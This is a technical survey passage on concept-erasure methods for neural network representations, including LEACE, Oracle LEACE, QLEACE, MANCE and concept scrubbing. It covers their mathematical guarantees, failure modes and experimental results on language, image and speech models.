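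The two studies also differed in how useful the erased concept was for the task. The erased background in the bird images predicted the right answer every time, while the hidden attribute in the photographs was only weakly related to smiling, so preserving it did little to help the network. A model is most likely to learn to work around an eraser during training when the erased concept helps with its task.

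### Erasers designed for nonlinear readers

To prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept, an eraser has to make the vector's whole distribution, not just its mean, the same in every class. It therefore needs a measure of difference that is zero only when the distributions are identical.

#### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, such as $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. If $x,x'$ are independent draws from one class and $y,y'$ from the other, then

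$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)].$$

With this kernel, the MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. In the opening example, with $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.577 within the first class, 0.333 within the second and 0.408 between them. The squared MMD is therefore 0.094, although the means are equal.

The LEOPARD method searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between classes while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. A projection can only delete directions, so it would have to delete the single entry $x$ altogether. A version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE works better, because in practice minimising the MMD does not reliably make the class means equal.

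The table shows results of this combined version on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies. New nonlinear classifiers were trained to predict gender, which the method erased, and profession, which it should preserve.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
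| Random baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Recovery of gender fell almost to the baseline, but the erasure did a lot of damage. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this kind of damage to using only linear projections, which often have to delete a large subspace to remove a nonlinear code.

#### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures dependence between the vector and the label with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE removes only the label's covariances with the vector's entries, whereas HSIC sums the squares of a much larger family of covariances, those between smooth nonlinear functions of the vector and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the vector and the label are independent.

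Earlier kernel methods mapped each vector into a space of nonlinear features and ran a linear eraser there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against readers that are linear in those features. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce the HSIC between their output and the unwanted label. The training also keeps the output dependent on the original vector and, when labels are available for a task to preserve, on those labels. Between rounds, a second step makes the useful information easier for the next network to retain.

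*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEOPARD and Obliviator in one framework, where they differ in the quantity they minimise. If either quantity were exactly zero over the whole population, no function could recover the concept from that vector. But neither method has a formula that reaches zero while preserving the useful information, so both minimise an estimate from a sample and stop when it is small.

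#### MANCE

MANCE uses probes rather than a measure of dependence. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept, calculates what change to each vector would weaken that prediction, and makes a small edit. To avoid damaging other information, it restricts the edit to directions in which similar unedited vectors vary. It repeats this many times and trains a new probe every eight rounds.

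The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with two simpler steps, LEACE and then a projection that deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. The comparison with other erasers covers 119 settings, of which 39 use text (from 13 language models and three concepts) and 80 use images.

They measured leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, and damage as the drop in accuracy on other concepts. The table gives average leakage in percentage points for the text settings, under two limits on damage. Each average covers only the settings in which the eraser stayed within the limit, and the number in brackets is the count of those settings, out of 39.

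| Eraser | At most 1 point of damage | At most 3 points of damage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE, then covariance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The covariance step roughly halved the leakage that LEACE left. Much of what a nonlinear probe could still read was therefore a difference in spread along just two directions, the simplest kind of difference after a difference in means. Removing the rest required further nonlinear erasure.

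The Obliviator row is less certain than the others. *MANCE* reports elsewhere that Obliviator stayed within these limits in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in those 13. *MANCE* also notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original vector, in which case the transformer's next layer cannot accept it.

### Failed probes are not a proof

MANCE++ leaves an average leakage of 0.0 points for one kind of probe, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The researchers describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees. The eraser also trains against small neural probes, so its success against a similar new probe does not show that it would block very different ways of recovering the concept. For each run, the researchers chose which round to report by its leakage on the test set, which probably makes the iterative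 erasers look slightly better than they are.

An estimated MMD or HSIC close to zero does not prove that the vector and the label are independent either. Suppose a vector has ten entries, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Any nine entries together are independent of the label, but all ten determine it. If the kernel's width is the typical distance between vectors, a common choice, the squared MMD between the classes is about $2\times10^{-13}$, far too small to detect in any realistic sample.

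But ten signs have only 1,024 possible combinations. Someone with several thousand labelled examples could record the label for each combination and classify almost every new vector correctly. A narrower kernel would give a larger MMD. The mixture of five widths that Saillenfest and Lemberger use would give about 0.004. The theorem about zero MMD holds for all these kernels, but the meaning of a small positive value depends heavily on the kernel.

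LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear predictors, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has trained. It therefore does not depend on how hard anyone has searched for a predictor that can recover the concept.

### The cost of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information an eraser can preserve if its output contains none about the label. Let $X$ be the original vector, $A$ the label and $Y$ the erased vector, computed from $X$ alone. If $I(Y;A)=0$, then

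$$I(Y;X)=I(Y;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A),$$

where $H(X\mid A)$ is the entropy of the vector once the label is known, a measure of how much it still varies. The eraser must therefore give up at least $H(X)-H(X\mid A)$, which is exactly the information the vector held about the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is at most one bit, however long the vector is.

A small example reaches this limit. Suppose four vectors are equally likely, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ for women and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for men. An eraser can map $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one output and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another. The output is independent of gender and preserves one of the two original bits.

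The result assumes finitely many possible vectors, each occurring in only one class. The paper's eraser reaches the limit when the classes have the same list of probabilities, possibly attached to different vectors, so it can pair the vectors one to one. If the probabilities differ, it has to choose some outputs at random and loses more information. The best such pairing is NP-hard to find, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits. For real embeddings, the method has to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

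The limit also depends only on the number of bits preserved, not on whether later computation can use them. In the example, the eraser preserves one bit whether it pairs a female surgeon's vector with a male surgeon's or with a male nurse's. A language model's next layer would probably work much better with the first pairing. Perfect erasure may therefore remove little information in principle and still disrupt the model badly.

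The limit shows only that little information has to be lost, not that anyone can find a suitable eraser efficiently. It is therefore compatible with the conjecture of Belrose and colleagues about general nonlinear adversaries. In the paper's setting, the vector determines the label, so an eraser that pairs vectors across classes must first distinguish the classes. This fits Belrose and colleagues' argument that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it.

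### When linear erasure may be enough

Linear erasure is most justified when the computation after the eraser is also linear, as in the small network whose second nonlinear layer Fel and colleagues removed. An eraser fitted just before the linear layer that computes a model's final scores has this advantage, unless someone feeds the model's choice among several classes to another reader.

Whether linear erasure is enough inside a transformer may depend on the concept. *MANCE* describes linear methods as already sufficient for removing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They were not sufficient for gender in biographies, where the control concept was profession, which correlates strongly with gender. Even MANCE++ brought a nonlinear gender probe down to chance for only 3 of the 13 language models when damage was limited to 1 point, and for 12 when the limit was 5 points.

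Nonlinear erasure of gender can therefore reduce profession accuracy by much less than the 14 to 26 points lost with LEOPARD, although the studies used different models and probes. The test used only one type of small reader, so it does not refute the conjecture about general adversaries.

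## Oracle and quadratic erasure

LEACE uses labels only during fitting, so it edits each new vector without knowing its label. A researcher studying a fixed set of labelled texts can use the labels in the edit itself. Oracle LEACE uses them to achieve linear guardedness with a smaller change, and QLEACE uses them to give all classes the same covariance as well as the same mean. However, an edit that depends on the label can leave a trace of the label behind, and a trained network may detect that trace more easily than the original concept.

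### Oracle LEACE

The research group EleutherAI derived Oracle LEACE in a 2023 blog post. The method uses regression to predict the vector from the label, the reverse of a linear probe, and keeps the part of the vector that the label does not explain.

1. Fit the least-squares prediction $\hat x=\mathbb E[x]+\Sigma_{xZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z-\mathbb E[Z])$. Here $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ is the covariance matrix of the label, and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which works even when the matrix has no ordinary inverse.
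2. Subtract the prediction from the vector. The residual has zero covariance with the label, as least-squares residuals always do.
3. Add the overall mean back, so that the average activation stays the same.

The result is

$$x'=x-\Sigma_{xZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z-\mathbb E[Z]).$$

For a class label, the regression predicts the class mean, so the edit shifts each class to make its mean equal the overall mean. For a yes-or-no label $Z$ coded 0 or 1, let $\delta$ be the mean of class 1 minus the mean of class 0, and let $p$ be the share of inputs with label 1. Then $x'=x+(p-Z)\,\delta$. If the classes are equally common, each moves by half of $\delta$ towards the other.

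No other edit that guards the label makes a smaller mean squared change. Let $x''$ be any competing edited vector with zero covariance with $Z$, and split its change into two parts, $x-x''=(x-x')+(x'-x'')$. The first part is a linear function of the label with mean zero, and the second has no covariance with the label. The cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb E\|x-x''\|^2=\mathbb E\|x-x'\|^2+\mathbb E\|x'-x''\|^2.$$

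The total is smallest when $x''=x'$. LEACE's output is one possible choice of $x''$, so LEACE changes the vectors at least as much as Oracle LEACE does.

The earlier coin-flip example for LEACE, with the vector $(z+u,\;u+v)$, shows why Oracle LEACE can change the vector less. The first entry has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so Oracle LEACE subtracts exactly $z$ and leaves $(u,\;u+v)$. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. Because LEACE uses only the vector, it cannot separate $z$ from $u$ in the first entry and also removes some of $u$.

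The size of the saving depends on how well a linear regression can predict the label from the vector. For a label that is a single number, with $\sigma$ the covariance between the vector and the label, the mean squared changes are

$$\text{LEACE: }\frac{\|\sigma\|^2}{\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma},\qquad\text{Oracle LEACE: }\frac{\|\sigma\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

The second divided by the first is the R² of that regression, which is 2/3 in the coin-flip example. Zhang and colleagues measured an R² of 0.903 for spatial extent at the layer they edited in AION-1, so an oracle edit of the averaged vectors would have been about 90% as large as theirs. For a concept with an R² of 0.1, the oracle edit would be a tenth as large. The oracle therefore helps most with concepts that are only weakly present in linear form.

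### Backfiring

Suppose an entry of the vector is always 0 or 1, and classes A and B are equally common. The entry equals 1 for a quarter of the inputs in class A and three quarters of those in class B. The class means differ by 0.5, so Oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to every value in class A and subtracts 0.25 from every value in class B.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the edit | 0 (75%), 1 (25%) | 0 (25%), 1 (75%) |
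| Mean before | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Values after the edit | 0.25 (75%), 1.25 (25%) | −0.25 (25%), 0.75 (75%) |
| Mean after | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the edit, the best possible rule for predicting the label from the entry was right 75% of the time. After the edit, the classes share no values, so a rule based on the four values is right every time. The mutual information between the entry and the label has risen from 0.19 bits to 1 bit.

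The certificate still holds because the class means are equal. The nonlinear classifier can separate the classes, which alternate along the line (B, A, B, A), because it can use three cut-offs where a linear classifier has only one. LEACE would have replaced every value with 0.5, which makes the mean squared change four times as large but leaves no information about the class.

A label-dependent edit can erase the label when the classes have the same shape and differ only in position, because shifting them together makes them identical, as in the coin-flip example. In the second example, the original values could only be 0 or 1, so a reader can work out how far each one moved and infer its label. The data processing argument that protects LEACE does not apply to label-dependent edits, because they use $Z$ directly.

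In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post therefore recommends ordinary LEACE instead of Oracle LEACE for data that will be used to train deep networks. It suggests that Oracle LEACE is most useful on the activations of a frozen, pretrained model, which cannot adapt to the traces. This reasoning is plausible, but the post offers it as a suspicion and reports no test on a frozen model.

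Even when the model is frozen, an attacker's classifier or a researcher's own nonlinear probe can learn the traces if it is trained on oracle-erased vectors. If the probe succeeds, the researcher cannot tell whether it found a remnant of the concept or a trace of the edit.

### Matching covariances with QLEACE

Oracle LEACE does not remove differences in spread between the classes, and a predictor that squares its input can use them. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the theory of guardedness to polynomial predictors, which at degree $N$ compute each class score from products of up to $N$ entries of the vector. They prove that if every such product has the same average in all classes, no predictor of degree $N$ beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.

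The proof is the same as for linear predictors, except that each class's average score now depends on the averages of these products. A converse holds for cross-entropy. If the best predictor of degree $N$ is a constant, the averages of all products up to that degree must match across classes.

For $N=1$ this is ordinary linear guardedness. For $N=2$ the classes need equal means and equal covariance matrices, and QLEACE is the eraser that achieves this. The theorem does not specify the shared mean and covariance, so Quirke and Belrose choose the pair that minimizes the mean squared change.

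#### Choosing the target

The derivation uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, where the cost here is squared distance. Let class $i$ have share $\lambda_i$, mean $m_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which must have an inverse. The best shared mean is the overall mean, $\bar m=\sum_i\lambda_im_i$. The best shared covariance matrix is the solution $S$ of

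$$S=\sum_i\lambda_i\left(S^{1/2}\Sigma_iS^{1/2}\right)^{1/2},$$

which an algorithm finds by repeated updates. With only one entry, the equation says that the target standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations.

QLEACE then applies a different affine map to each class:

$$T_i(x)=A_i(x-m_i)+\bar m,\qquad A_i=\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_i^{1/2}S\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}.$$

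The map centres the class, stretches or shrinks it so that its covariance is $S$, and moves it to the shared mean. Many matrices produce this covariance, since any of them can be combined with a rotation that leaves $S$ unchanged, but $A_i$ moves the vectors least. If all classes have the same covariance, every $A_i$ is the identity matrix, and QLEACE reduces to Oracle LEACE.

In the earlier example of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, LEACE and Oracle LEACE change nothing. QLEACE multiplies the values in the first class by 1.5 and those in the second by 0.75, so both classes have a standard deviation of 1.5. Normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviation are identical, so no reader can distinguish the classes here after QLEACE.

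QLEACE does not help with the entry that is always 0 or 1. Both classes have a variance of 0.1875 in that entry, so QLEACE makes the same edit as Oracle LEACE and also raises the best accuracy to 100%.

#### An earlier version for two classes

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel et al., 2024) had already derived a transport map of this form for two classes. The map was designed for steering, so it leaves one class unchanged and moves the other to match the first one's mean and covariance. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 2, it doubles every value in the narrower class. The mean squared change over both classes is 0.5, twice that of QLEACE, which moves each class partway toward the other.

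Matching both moments also removes a kind of clustering. The expected squared distance between two independent vectors is $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i$ if both come from class $i$, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2+\|m_1-m_2\|^2$ if they come from different classes, where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of the entries. The edit makes these distances equal, so on average a biography of a woman is no closer to other women's biographies than to men's. A vector's nearest neighbours could still come disproportionately from one class, but in a test on biographies, about 52% of a vector's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is the rate expected by chance.

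Singh and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to predict professions from the edited vectors. They compared how often the classifiers recognised men's and women's true professions, and combined the gaps across 28 professions.

| Edit | Gap, BERT | Gap, Llama 2 7B | Profession accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.143 | 79.9% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.133 | 79.7% |
| Means matched | 0.141 | 0.139 | 79.7% |
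| Means and covariances matched | 0.093 | 0.085 | 78.5% |

Matching the covariances narrowed the gap much more than matching the means did, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The language models were frozen and the new classifier was linear, and both conditions favour this kind of edit.

In the experiment, a small neural network predicted gender from each vector, with 96.8% accuracy on development data, and the edit used this prediction instead of the true gender. This removes the need for labels at the time of use, and the edit cannot add information about the label because it depends only on the vector. But using predictions weakens the certificate. In the example with values 0 and 1, the best prediction is class A for 0 and class B for 1, so the shift turns 0 into 0.25 and 1 into 0.75. The class means become 0.375 and 0.625, which are closer than before but still different.

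### Quadratic erasure without a label-dependent map

Quirke and Belrose explain geometrically how QLEACE can reveal a label. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so all images fit inside a box with one dimension for each value in the image. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, which turns the box into a differently slanted shape for each class. A sufficiently expressive network may learn to recognise these shapes and infer the label from them.

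Their first alternative, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), applies the same map to every image, so it cannot add label information. It begins with LEACE. It then compares each class's covariance matrix with the average across classes, deletes the direction in which any class differs most from that average, recomputes the matrices, and repeats. Deleting a direction is cruder than rescaling it, and the procedure has to stop before it deletes too much, so some differences in covariance remain.

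In language models, a similar label-free step, the covariance step of MANCE++, roughly halved the average leakage that LEACE left, but the remaining leakage varied widely between concepts. *MANCE* reports that after this step a nonlinear probe's accuracy was still 14.8 percentage points above the majority-class baseline for gender and 11.5 points above it for whether a response was safe, but almost exactly at the baseline for sycophancy. Deleting three or more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to harm other concepts.

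The second alternative of Quirke and Belrose edits the dataset directly by gradient-based optimisation. It starts from the original images and adjusts their pixels to simultaneously reduce the differences between class means and between class covariances, as well as the distance from the original images, while constraining every pixel to its permitted range. The method produces a modified dataset but no function that could edit a new image.

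Only ALF-QLEACE is guaranteed not to inject label information, although Quirke and Belrose say that both approximations avoid it. The gradient-based method uses the labels to decide how to change each image, so it could in principle leave a trace of them. But the pixel constraint rules out the slanted boxes, and Quirke and Belrose found no backfiring in their experiments with this method.

### Learning from erased images

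Quirke and Belrose tested the erasers by training image classifiers on erased data. They started from the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn from means and covariances before more complicated statistics. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), for roughly the first 1,000 training steps, a network learning to remove noise from photographs did equally well on real photographs and on random samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. If networks learn from means and covariances first, making those statistics uninformative about the class should slow learning.

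The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), CIFARNet (a related dataset) and Street View House Numbers (photographs of digits). The concept to erase was the image's class, which the networks were trained to predict. Quirke and Belrose treated each image as a single vector of pixel values. They trained plain feed-forward networks and LeNet, an early convolutional design, on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the attention-based Swin Transformer V2.

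They measured difficulty by prequential description length, which is equivalent to training on more and more data, recording the cross-entropy loss on validation images each time, and taking the area under the curve. The area is large when a network needs many examples before it predicts well, so it measures how quickly the network learns. The final loss separately measures how well the network predicts after training on the whole dataset.

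LEACE raised both measures across the models and datasets. Making the feed-forward networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce the effect. Linear erasure delayed learning, but the networks still learned to classify the images.

#### The late drop in loss

QLEACE usually slowed learning in the feed-forward networks more than LEACE did. Early in training, Swin and ConvNeXt did worse on QLEACE-edited images than on images edited by any other method. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss fell abruptly and finished below the loss of models trained on unedited images.

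With QLEACE, Swin's loss stayed high for a long time, so its description length was higher than on the unedited data and close to its description length with LEACE. ConvNeXt's loss also fell late, but its description length was lower with QLEACE than with any other eraser. QLEACE also backfired on CIFARNet for all feed-forward networks with two or three layers.

An experimenter who had stopped training after ten epochs would have called QLEACE the strongest eraser. Any check that trains a nonlinear probe only briefly on label-edited vectors runs the same risk, because a probe's failure early in training is weak evidence that it would also fail in a longer run.

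People can recognise most of the objects in these photographs, so the unedited images must already contain most of the information about their classes, and the edit cannot have added much in total. The "injected information" is probably a second cue that is hard to discover but very reliable once found. This cue helps on a new image only if someone has used that image's true label to edit it.

#### Results after normalisation

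In another experiment, Quirke and Belrose first rescaled each pixel value in CIFAR-10 to have mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the description lengths for the base size of each model, with higher numbers meaning slower learning.

| Architecture | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
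| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

For ConvNeXt, QLEACE cut the description length to a third of its value on unedited images. LEACE raised it by only 0.11, about the size of the reported uncertainties (0.09 for unedited images and 0.15 for LEACE), so it had little effect, if any, on this architecture.

The gradient-based method slowed learning in every row of the table. In feed-forward networks it slowed learning less than QLEACE did, which Quirke and Belrose take as a sign that some quadratic information remained accessible. People could still easily identify the edited pictures. Making the means and covariances nearly equal therefore removed very little of the information that a capable nonlinear reader could use.

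On images without normalisation, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it applies LEACE first and then deletes further directions. Quirke and Belrose suggested that these deletions partly evened out the variances in the data, which can help training. If so, normalising the images beforehand should have removed the advantage. It did for feed-forward networks and LeNet but not for ConvNeXt or Swin, and they call the outcome ambiguous.

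They conclude that quadratic erasers are unreliable and should be used with caution, while LEACE reliably makes a feature harder to learn. They attribute backfiring to all the quadratic methods, but the results they describe show it only for QLEACE. The approximations had a milder problem, which was that they sometimes slowed learning less than a simpler eraser did. LEACE is reliable only in the sense that it consistently slowed learning. This is useful for studying how networks learn, but a network that trains for long enough can still learn the concept.

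All these networks learned from scratch on erased data, so the experiments support EleutherAI's warning about training on label-dependent edits. They do not test its advice that such edits are suitable for frozen models.

### The certificates still cover one vector

Oracle erasure makes a smaller edit and quadratic erasure meets a stronger condition, but when either is applied to a transformer one position at a time, its guarantee still covers only single activation vectors. Neither eraser changes the joint encoding, which stores the label in the product of two entries at different positions, because the means and covariances at each position already match across labels.

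QLEACE equalises the average products of two entries within one vector. Attention scores are also sums of products of two entries, but those entries can come from different vectors. Products across vectors carry a great deal of information in language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the frequencies of short token sequences are equivalent to moments of the embedding vectors. For example, if each token's vector has a single 1 that identifies the token, the frequency of "not good" is the average product of the "not" entry at one position and the "good" entry at the next. QLEACE does not constrain that average, because its guarantee covers only single vectors.

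Fitting a map on one kind of position and applying it to another causes a simpler problem. In a test of toxicity reduction, Singh and colleagues fitted their maps on the last token of complete sentences, then applied them at every step while GPT-2 generated text. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 25% to 16% when the maps matched means, and to 9% when they matched both means and covariances. Several other methods did better, and the researchers say this mismatch may be the reason.

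#### Traces at many positions

An oracle edit for a sequence label uses that label at every position, so any weak traces it leaves could plausibly add up across a context. None of the experiments described here measured this, but a constructed example shows how it could happen.

Suppose the entry that is 0 or 1 has normally distributed noise added to it, with standard deviation 0.3, and each position draws its value and noise independently given the label. Before the edit, the fractional part of the entry (its distance above the next whole number below) carries no information about the label. After the oracle shift, fractional parts cluster around 0.25 in class A and around 0.75 in class B. Because of the noise, a rule that guesses class A when the fractional part is below 0.5, and class B otherwise, is right only 61% of the time at a single position. A majority vote is right about 86% of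 the time over 25 positions and about 99% over 101.

In the unedited context, the plain average of the entry would also have revealed the label. The oracle edit removed that cue but created another that the certificate does not cover. A frozen model probably has no component that computes fractional parts, which is a reason to take EleutherAI's advice seriously, but a reader trained on the edited context could learn to compute them. Real positions are also not independent, and if they all held copies of the same trace, combining them would add no information.

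In models that generate text from left to right, the vector at a word can depend only on that word and those before it, but the label may depend on later words. If a biography begins "The surgeon trained in Leeds" and mentions "her" only in the next sentence, an oracle edit for gender would shift the vector at "surgeon" according to that later pronoun. The edit could therefore give early positions information that they could not have had in the unedited model. LEACE cannot do this, because its edit at a position depends only on the vector at that position.

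## What a guarantee for the whole sequence requires

A guarantee for a whole context must constrain all the activation vectors in that context jointly. Remedies range from requiring zero covariance at every position to removing chosen tokens from the computation.

### Zero covariance at every position

The weakest requirement is that the vector at each position has zero covariance with the sequence label. This is enough to guard every fixed linear combination of the vectors.

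If all inputs share a fixed layout, an engineer can fit a separate LEACE eraser at each position. Ordinary text has no fixed layout, so in practice one matrix $A$ usually edits every position. If $\sigma_j$ is the covariance between the vector at position $j$ and the label, the shared matrix must satisfy

$$A\,\sigma_j=0\quad\text{for every }j,$$

so it has to delete the whole span of $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$. The smallest such edit follows from the LEACE formula, using the pooled covariance matrix for whitening and $[\sigma_1\;\cdots\;\sigma_n]$ in place of $\Sigma_{xZ}$.

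Using the same eraser at every position can remove information unrelated to the label. Suppose position 1 holds $(z,u)$ and position 2 holds $(v,z)$, where $z$ is the label and $z$, $u$ and $v$ are independent coin flips coded +1 and −1. Separate erasers leave $(0,u)$ and $(v,0)$. A shared eraser has to delete both directions, so it also destroys $u$ and $v$.

For a token label, the vector at each position must also have zero covariance with the labels of other tokens, because attention may have copied information about those labels there. Ordinary LEACE can enforce this if the engineer gives each vector a label that lists its neighbours' tags as well as its own. But each extra tag from a set of 18 can add 17 directions to erase. In BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, covering a token's own tag and those of 45 neighbours could require erasing every direction in the space. LEACE would erase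 fewer directions if those for different tags overlap.

Fitting a separate eraser for each position takes a lot of data, because each input supplies only one training vector per position. An attacker with access to 1,024 positions can add up the small errors left at each one. Under a rough formula from He and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the total number of vector entries across positions, so 1,024 positions would need about a thousand times as many examples as one.

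Even with unlimited data, the joint encoding from the earlier examples passes this test unchanged.

### Concept scrubbing

If a concept can return after each attention step, an engineer can erase it again at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. Their algorithm fits the erasers in order:

1. Compute the vectors entering the first layer for a large sample of labelled text.
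2. Fit LEACE on those vectors and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
4. Fit the next eraser on the result, and continue to the last layer.

The order in which erasers are fitted matters because an early edit can change which directions carry the concept in later layers. Suppose a layer computes $z$ twice, once from a linear trace and once from a nonlinear one, and writes the difference into an empty entry. In the unedited model the difference is always zero, so an eraser fitted on those activations leaves the entry unchanged. Once an earlier eraser has removed the linear trace, the entry contains $z$ in full. An eraser fitted on the edited activations would remove it.

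When fitting in sequence, an engineer can avoid repeated computation by storing the activations of the whole sample. These took up to 500 gigabytes in the original experiments. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

#### The 2023 results

*LEACE* reports the effect of scrubbing part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The random control deleted the same number of directions at every layer. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not the context.

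| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attributed the larger losses under spectral removal to damage to other features. Some of the loss under LEACE may have the same cause. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the predictor that ignores context, a larger loss than one would expect from removing part of speech alone.

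The random control may also have been too weak. Neeraj and Sarkar tested sparse autoencoder features from their jet classifier against random directions, at a threshold that 5% of ordinary features should have passed, but between 9% and 63% did. They think more passed because random directions mostly miss the small part of the space that affects the output.

Researchers still use scrubbing as a causal test. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied it to syntactic features in machine translation and semantic parsing models, and compared the models' predictions before and after scrubbing.

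#### Between two erasures

Scrubbing's guarantee covers the vectors only at the points where an eraser acts. A full layer runs between two such points, and its feed-forward part can use a label that attention has just decoded.

The feed-forward layer can also hide the label from the next eraser. Suppose attention has written $z$ into a vector that already holds an independent random sign $a$. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

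$$|a+z|-1=az.$$

Both $a$ and the product $az$ have zero covariance with $z$, so the next eraser deletes $z$ and leaves them in place. In the following layer, two more units recover $z$ by computing $|a+az|-1$. The small networks that Fel and colleagues trained around an eraser learned to use a nonlinear code, but a frozen model has had no training that would favour one.

A second eraser between attention and the feed-forward layer would prevent the first step of this example, because it would delete $z$ before the feed-forward layer could encode it. But it would not stop the feed-forward layer from decoding a code already in the vector.

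*Poly-attention* describes the difficulty self-attention has with three related tokens, but this difficulty does not protect a concept from being recovered over several layers. If the label is the product of three signs at different positions, one layer can multiply two of them. Their product has zero covariance with the label, so the eraser does not remove it, and the next layer can multiply it by the third sign to recover the label.

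#### Scrubbing gender from speech models

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, measured how much erased information a single layer can restore. They erased the speaker's gender at the input of every layer in two speech recognition transformers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They averaged each recording's vectors over time and trained linear probes at each layer's input, just after erasure, and at its output, before the next erasure.

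The probes were close to chance at the inputs but recovered gender almost completely at the outputs of Wav2Vec2's early layers, so one layer was enough to undo the erasure. The last two layers did not restore gender information at all.

A nonlinear probe could still detect gender in the erased inputs, especially in the early layers, which explains part of the recovery. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the rest to the layer's greater capacity. Attention between moments in the recording could also explain it, because information in the relation between positions is not visible in an average.

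They attribute the difference between early and late layers to where the models store gender. In the early layers, linear probes could detect gender at all ten evenly spaced points in each recording. In the last four layers, they could detect it only near the start and end. In the final layer of Wav2Vec2, a probe trained at one end also worked at the other, so the two positions encoded gender along similar directions, and an eraser shared between them would need to delete very little.

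Scrubbing hardly affected Wav2Vec2's transcriptions of audiobooks, where the word error rate went from 2.76% to 2.77%. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%.

### Matching moments of the whole sequence

A guarantee that rules out the joint encoding has to cover products of entries from different positions. One way is to concatenate all the vectors into one long vector and give it the same mean and covariance matrix in every class, as QLEACE does for a single activation vector. No quadratic predictor given the whole context could then beat a constant guess. In the joint encoding, the entries $s$ and $sz$ have covariance +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so this eraser would have to change them.

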